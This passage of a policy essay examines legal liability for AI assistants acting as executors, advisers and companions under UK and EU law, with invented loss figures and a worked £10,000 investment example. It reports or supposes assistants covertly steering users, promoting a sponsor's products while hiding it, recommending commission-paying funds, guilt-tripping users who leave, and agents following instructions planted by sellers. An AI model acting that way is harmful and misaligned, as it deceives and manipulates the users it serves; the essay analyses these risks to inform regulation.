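The user is also unlikely to sue, because they believe their new views are correct. Their neighbours may notice the change and suffer from it, but they never used the product and have no contract with its provider.

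### Whether the law can cope

Smakman gives general reasons why victims struggle to get redress. The UK has no statute aimed at AI, so victims depend on laws written for other purposes, and the stronger protections often apply fully or not at all. Victims can't easily get evidence. Nobody has settled how careful a developer must be, so an assistant's invented legal citation doesn't by itself prove negligence. Some harms, such as a changed opinion, don't fit existing legal categories.

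Smakman's other reason is that users who trust an assistant may never notice its mistakes, yet the law may expect them to have taken opportunities to limit their losses. A provider that wins its users' trust could therefore weaken their legal claims.

The Taskforce disagrees about how serious some of these problems are. If a company failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the victim's favour. Experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have happened. Courts can reduce a victim's damages if the victim was partly at fault, but the Taskforce expects this mainly in commercial disputes, which should reassure consumers who trusted an assistant too much.

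The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Taskforce examined whether courts could decide a claim, while AWO examined whether people could get effective redress in practice. The Taskforce also excluded deliberate harm and, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, data protection and competition claims, among others. The Taskforce's optimism therefore doesn't extend to a provider that steers users on purpose. Its view is most convincing for a large loss with an obvious cause, such as a firm's £2 million payment to the wrong account. A consumer who has lost £200 without knowing why is much closer to AWO's scenarios. The Joint Committee likewise found the law "patchy and confused" and concluded that some people would suffer harm without redress.

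### The roles side by side

The table describes typical cases in England and Wales.

| | Executor | Adviser | Interlocutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where harm first falls | Money, accounts, private data or other people | The user's decision, then their health, money or rights | The user's feelings, beliefs or relationships |
| How soon it shows | Often within days, though steering may never show | After the user acts, sometimes years later | Over weeks or months, if at all |
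| Whether it can be reversed | Often for purchases; rarely for leaked data | Easily before the user acts; sometimes not afterwards | Slowly and uncertainly |
| Who can detect it | The user, from a bank statement; the provider, from its logs | A professional or another reliable source | Friends and family; researchers who compare many users |
| Evidence a victim could produce | Receipts, bank records and perhaps logs | The saved answer and proof of having followed it | Conversations, but little that links them to the harm |
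| Closest law | Consumer, payment and contract law | Negligence and the rules of the profession concerned | Negligence for psychiatric illness; data protection; medical-device law if the purpose is medical |

People harmed by an executor usually have the strongest evidence, because executors leave the best records. Steering is an exception. When the assistant is an interlocutor, friends and family are often best placed to notice a change in the user, but a user who becomes isolated sees less of them.

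### Expected loss, with invented numbers

For executors and advisers, a simple formula puts the risks on one scale:

expected loss per use = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × loss if nobody does

All the numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of error | Chance it goes uncaught | Loss | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor that pays bills | 1% | 60% | £80 | £0.48 |
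| Adviser on household finances | 5% | 25% | £80 | £1.00 |

The adviser does more harm per use than the executor because it makes five times as many mistakes, even though its user catches most of them. But if the executor pays 300 bills a year and the adviser answers 30 questions, the executor's mistakes cost its user £144 a year and the adviser's only £30. By the same formula, an approval screen that halved the share of wrong payments that go uncaught would save the executor's user £72 a year.

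An average can hide rare disasters. If one payment in 100,000 also emptied a £20,000 savings account, the expected loss per payment would rise by only 20p, but most people would worry about that risk far more than about the other 48p.

The formula works badly for interlocutors because it depends on an identifiable error. A companion can be kind and accurate in every conversation and still leave its user with fewer friends. It is also unclear who would catch the problem, since the user's own judgement may be changing.

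A better method is to compare groups of people over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to use a companion and another 1,000 to go without one. After a year, 80 people in the companion group have lost touch with their closest friends, compared with 50 in the other group. If the companion protected nobody from isolation, it isolated 30 people. At 300 conversations per person, that is one case for every 10,000 conversations, but someone who read all 10,000 would not find a single conversation that caused the isolation.

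On the same numbers, the victims would struggle in court. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. Without further evidence, the chance that the companion was responsible for any one of the 80 isolated people is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, so all 80 would lose, although the companion had harmed 30 of them.

English courts have sometimes relaxed this test. In *Fairchild* (2002), scientists couldn't establish which exposure had caused an illness, and the court accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. But A&O Shearman note that courts haven't applied this approach outside personal injury, which doesn't include losing touch with one's friends.

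### Effects on markets, politics and skills

An assistant can change a society without noticeably harming its user. If two kettles are equally good and cost the same, a user loses nothing when the assistant picks one of them. But if the assistant picks the same one for ten million people, the other manufacturer may go out of business, and users may lose money later if the surviving manufacturer raises its prices.

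The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Dilemmas and Regulation of Delegation* lists distorted markets and greater monopoly power among the risks of assistants. The Institute had already observed in 2024 that large technology companies were using their existing market power to place assistants between people and the online services they use. This concern applies most directly to executors because they spend the money. The DRCF also warns that a failure can spread widely when many products run on the same few models. A single faulty update could affect thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses at once.

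Better assistants could also improve markets. If they switched millions of inattentive customers to cheaper insurance, insurers would have less reason to overcharge loyal customers, and people without an assistant would benefit too.

In politics, a very small effect on each person can matter. Suppose 30 million people vote, a fifth of them use the same assistant, and it moves one in 100 of those users from one party to its main rival. Those 60,000 switches would change the gap between the parties by 120,000 votes. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant, which involved 3,160 people, couldn't distinguish a shift of one percentage point from no effect. An experiment of that size could therefore miss an influence large enough to decide a close election. Rival assistants with different leanings might partly cancel each other out, but that is less likely if one product dominates.

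The Institute also expects widespread loss of skills, though each decision to delegate can be sensible. For example, a trainee solicitor who lets an assistant draft every letter finishes sooner, and the client may pay less. Ten years later, the firm needs someone who can spot the assistant's mistakes, but the former trainee has had little practice at writing letters.

The law may hasten this. According to the Taskforce, professionals can be negligent if they don't use AI when a competent colleague would have, or if they don't check its output. The more consistently they use it, the less they practice the work they are supposed to check.

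## Whether rules should follow the role

Supporters of role-based rules argue that when an assistant takes over a person's job, the company behind it should owe the user roughly what that person would have owed. The argument has four premises:

1. The risks of assistants differ by function.
2. A regulator can tell which function an assistant serves.
3. Suitable duties already exist for people who perform that function.
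4. Firms cannot escape those duties by relabelling their products.

Assistants are sorted by function because each role carries different risks. Whether role-based rules would work depends on regulators being able to classify assistants correctly and on firms being unable to avoid the rules by relabeling their products. Building on existing legal duties would be quicker than writing new law.

### Whether the risks differ enough

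The argument for setting rules by role is that different roles carry different risks. A spending limit protects someone whose assistant pays bills, but it can't help someone who has stopped seeing friends because of a companion assistant. The objection is that the stakes matter more than the function. An executor might reorder coffee or manage a pension, and an adviser might recommend mattresses or blood thinners. The function is the same within each pair, but mistakes with a pension or blood thinners can do far more harm.

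The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would grade AI systems by the seriousness of the risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's examples of low-risk uses are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. A single purchase is usually low-risk, but an assistant that steers a million customers into overpaying by £40 each costs them £40 million in total. A scheme that assesses each use separately would still class that assistant as low-risk.

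Rules should follow an assistant's role only in part. The role determines which safeguards could work, but how strict they should be depends on the stakes. Coffee orders and pension transfers both need a spending limit, for example, while only the pension transfer needs a person to confirm it. A rule against steering users need not change with the role, because a provider can steer them in any role and has the same reason to do so.

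### Whether a regulator can tell

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of legal definitions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. Lawmakers could write one, but they would have more trouble separating advice from conversation, because no technical setting distinguishes the two and some people who start with practical questions end up confiding in the same product. A regulator that classified assistants by use might have to read private conversations, which would be a serious intrusion.

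Regulators can apply rules by role without classifying every message. They can see whether an assistant is connected to bank accounts without reading what users write, and they can test for other roles with simulated users, as researchers did when they sent goodbye messages to companion apps.

The law also often classifies people by what they did on a particular occasion. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) gives the example of ERISA, the American law on workplace pensions and benefits. Under ERISA, a company that serves a pension plan becomes a fiduciary to the extent that it controls the plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee. In that work it must act loyally and prudently for the plan's members, but it can be an ordinary supplier in everything else it does.

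A test of this kind suits an assistant with several roles, but it works mainly after the assistant has been used. A court can decide that a past conversation was investment advice. A regulator that wants to license or test a product before release has to predict its roles, and for a general-purpose assistant the only safe assumption is that it will fill every role. Role-based rules are therefore easier to use for liability than for approval before sale.

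### Whether human duties fit

Executors closely resemble human agents, who must generally follow instructions, avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest and account for the client's money. Human advisers in medicine, law and finance have professional duties, and often licences. Existing law fits companions worst, because it imposes duties on therapists but hardly any on friends. Legislatures that wanted to regulate companions therefore had to write new statutes.

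Even a suitable duty may depend on having a human professional who owes it. ZwillGen, a law firm, distinguishes the duty of care (whether someone did the work well) from the duty of loyalty (whose interests came first). A provider can measure an assistant's error rate, but disloyal advice can look competent. In an ordinary firm, the professional owes the client loyalty. If one human adviser nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts, spending one minute a month on each would take about 167 hours, roughly a full working month.

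The natural reply is to place the duty on the firm, since companies can already be fiduciaries. It then matters which firm, because developers control a model's basic behaviour, while the businesses that deploy it control its permissions and goals. A developer may not know that an investment platform using its model has told the assistant to favour funds that pay commission.

### Intended purpose and the EU's tiers

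Many legal duties depend on a product's intended purpose, so a firm can avoid a rule by describing its product differently, as the makers of health chatbots and AI therapists have already shown. The advantage of basing duties on intended purpose is that a firm can know them before it sells anything. A knife company doesn't have to meet the standards for surgical instruments just because a customer might operate on someone with a kitchen knife.

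The EU's AI Act relies heavily on intended purpose, which it defines by the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. The Act took effect in stages. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Category | What falls in it | When the rules apply |
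|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | For example, manipulation that causes significant harm | Since February 2025; two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk: listed uses | Systems intended for certain uses in eight areas, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | Products, or their safety components, that already need an outside safety check | From 2 August 2028 |
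| Transparency duties | Among others, systems that talk to people, which must disclose that they are AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models underneath, whatever anyone builds on them | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

A system can be in more than one category, and few specific duties apply to a system that is in none. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the amendment did not defer the duty to disclose that a system is AI. Much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

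The eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. They group systems by subject more than by function. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. An assistant that advises a manager which job applicants to reject is therefore in the same category as one that rejects them itself.

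### An assistant sold for everything

A general-purpose assistant has no single intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

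The guidelines' approach is a good answer to relabelling because it covers everything a firm tells its customers. But the guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The draft could also cover too much. ChatGPT can rank CVs, so unless OpenAI clearly excluded that use everywhere, a product that many people use to reword emails would have to meet the standards for recruitment software. If OpenAI did exclude it, an employer who turned ChatGPT into a recruitment tool anyway could take on the provider's duties.

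Yet marketing a system for many uses doesn't make it high-risk for those that aren't on the Act's list, such as keeping a lonely person company or recommending shares. The entries on private finance cover creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance, which the law firm Gowling WLG summarises as personal insurance and financial risk scoring. An assistant could therefore be high-risk because it is occasionally used to process CVs, even though few of the Act's rules cover its nightly use as a confidant.

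The separate rules for general-purpose models don't close this gap, because they don't determine whether an assistant should ask about a user's debts before recommending a fund. Providers must document each model, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, which the provider must assess and reduce. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

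### A duty of loyalty in every role

Another approach avoids classification by requiring every provider to put its users first. Sally Hubbard makes part of this case in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). She argues that most people assume an AI agent works for them, but the company that controls it may profit from surveillance or from a cut of each sale. She wants AI agents that do the work of human agents, such as estate agents or lawyers, to have the same fiduciary duties, and she also calls for audits and more competition. Her proposal still depends partly on role, and it is unclear whether it would cover an AI companion, since a friend is not an agent in the legal sense.

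Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, goes further in an essay for his training company, TeachPrivacy. He bases the duty on power and trust instead of on a job. Companies that collect and use people's personal data would be "information fiduciaries" and would owe those people loyalty, confidentiality and honesty about conflicts of interest. This would cover a companion that has stored its user's secrets. Fiduciary law can also make outsiders liable for inducing a breach, so a mattress company that paid to have an assistant steer users toward its products might be liable.

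Under such a duty of loyalty, nobody would have to decide when a father's questions about his son's medicine became a conversation about his fear. But it is unclear what loyalty requires of a companion when its user wants to talk until three in the morning and also needs sleep. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, whom Solove quotes, make the duty easier to apply by framing it mainly as a ban on designs that conflict with the user's best interests. A court could then find that a provider broke the duty by making users feel guilty for leaving, without having to define a good friendship.

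Loyalty doesn't guarantee competence, since an assistant with no conflict of interest can still recommend the wrong dose. Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. An executor loyal to its user might send a shop a false complaint to get a refund, so a duty of loyalty needs limits, like the rules that forbid lawyers to lie to a court for their clients. ZwillGen notes that developers also have duties to their shareholders, although investment firms already owe duties to both shareholders and clients.

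Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar would rather change who controls the assistant. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they propose agents that run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud and have no competing obligations to a platform. That would require open technical standards, public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rivals. Amazon, for example, has tried to keep Perplexity's and Meta's agents out of its store.

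An agent of this kind would not earn commissions for a platform, but a seller could still plant hidden instructions for it to read, and there might be no company watching for attacks. It would also have to compete with free products. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar themselves expect platform agents to be the default, because the platforms already have the users and have invested billions in AI.

### Existing law and the case against new duties

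The members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, who regulate competition, finance, data protection and communications, agree that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". A firm remains responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its agent is. General law has an advantage over role-based rules, because a ban on misleading customers applies to an assistant whatever its maker calls it.

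Industry representatives make a similar case. TSO's account of a DRCF discussion between regulators and businesses describes strong agreement that the UK's framework is sound and that firms want clarity about it rather than a new regime for AI. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told MPs and peers they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide. Role-based rules could make standards less consistent, because governments may define each new category differently, as California and New York already do when they separate companions from practical tools. Duplicate duties also raise costs without adding protection.

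These firms would bear the cost of new duties, so their view is hardly neutral, but their argument deserves an answer. A law can apply to an agent and still give its user little help. A customer whose assistant bought an overpriced sofa has rights under consumer law, but may never find out that a cheaper one was available. Existing law can also apply in unexpected ways. Ashurst's *DRCF* warns that an agent that gathers information from several websites might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. The provider would then have to assess the risk of users finding illegal content, which has little to do with whether the agent compares prices honestly.

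Product liability is a poor tool against disloyalty. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply strict liability to software as well as physical goods. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a bad investment. ZwillGen adds that a product can be safe and work as intended, yet still sacrifice the user's interests for profit. Lawmakers could widen the meaning of "defect" to include disloyal design, but courts would then have to examine business incentives as well as faults.

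The EU is also rewriting its consumer law. The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices and ban businesses from designing online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force.

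The ban on manipulation could cover assistants in all three roles, but the article on personalised advertising bans only advertisements that use sensitive data or target someone the business is reasonably certain is a minor. It omits an earlier option to ban personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerable consumers more generally. An assistant that offers an unemployed woman an expensive course after a rejection letter might break the rule on manipulation but not the one on advertising.

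The proposal's effect on AI agents is less clear. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* lists AI shopping agents among the things the proposal would regulate, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats the proposal's protection of consumers who use AI agents as an open question. In a statement published in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), retail associations want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps, and to avoid new burdens for businesses that already comply.

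### Putting the duty on developers

Most UK law that could apply to AI takes effect when someone deploys a system, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators can't test a system before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee therefore recommended an AI Bill and a single regulator in September 2026. The bill would require everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and their duties would depend on their place in the chain and the gravity of the risk. It would ban the most dangerous uses and require advance approval for other high-risk systems.

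The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework, but warns that no single approach is enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a similar debate in the EU, including the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and the renewed calls for a replacement.

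Developers can object that they can't foresee everything their customers will do with a general-purpose model. If they were liable for all of it, they might refuse to supply small firms, and a platform would have less reason to avoid telling its assistant to push expensive funds. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, English law already limits liability to foreseeable harm, which partly addresses this objection.

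Graded duties could further address this problem. A developer could test whether its model will obey an instruction to promote a sponsor's products and hide that it is doing so, as chatbots did in the ebook experiment. The platform would be responsible for giving the instruction.

### One assistant and one investment

Suppose a UK user asks a general-purpose assistant how to invest £10,000. It recommends a fund that charges 1.2% a year and pays the assistant's provider a commission, although a nearly identical fund charges 0.2%. It never asks when the user will need the money, and the user needs £4,000 of it for a roof repair next spring. The user agrees, and the assistant buys the fund.

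The assistant was disloyal in its choice of fund, which costs the user about £100 in the first year. It was also careless in leaving out the question, which could cost the user much more. If the fund falls by 20% before spring, the user will have to sell units bought for £5,000 to raise £4,000 for the roof.

| Approach | What it requires of the advice | What it requires of the purchase | Main weakness here |
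|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based rules | Authorisation, questions about the user's needs, no commission | Authorisation to deal, obedience to instructions, records | The provider may deny that it gave advice |
| EU AI Act, if the user were in the EU | Disclosure that the assistant is AI | Nothing specific to investing | Investing is not a listed use |
| Duty of loyalty | The cheaper fund | No hidden gain from the trade | Doesn't by itself require the question about the roof |
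| Agent under the user's control | No platform's interests in the recommendation | Only the permissions the user has set | Nobody guarantees its competence |
| Consumer and data law | No misleading claims, fair use of personal data | The user's genuine agreement | The user may never learn of the cheaper fund |
| Product liability | Little, because the loss is purely financial | Little, for the same reason | Doesn't treat disloyalty as a defect |
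| Duties on developers | Tests of whether the model asks before it recommends | Tests of whether it buys without permission | The developer may not know about the commission |

The UK already has role-based rules for this case, since a firm would generally need authorisation both to make the recommendation and to carry out the purchase. Acting without it is a crime, and the customer can often recover the money. These rules depend on what the business does, not on what it calls its product, though they are largely untested on general-purpose assistants. If the firm is authorised, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also applies to its use of agents, as the DRCF confirms, so it must act to deliver good outcomes for customers.

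Without those rules, the user would probably have to claim negligence and overcome the provider's disclaimers, because claims for purely financial loss generally depend on whether the provider took on responsibility, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* confirms.

A duty of loyalty would deal with the £100 a year, and it could be worded the same way for a companion or a bill-payer. The £1,000 loss on the roof money also needs a duty of care, which has to follow the role because a court can't apply it without knowing what a competent adviser would have asked.
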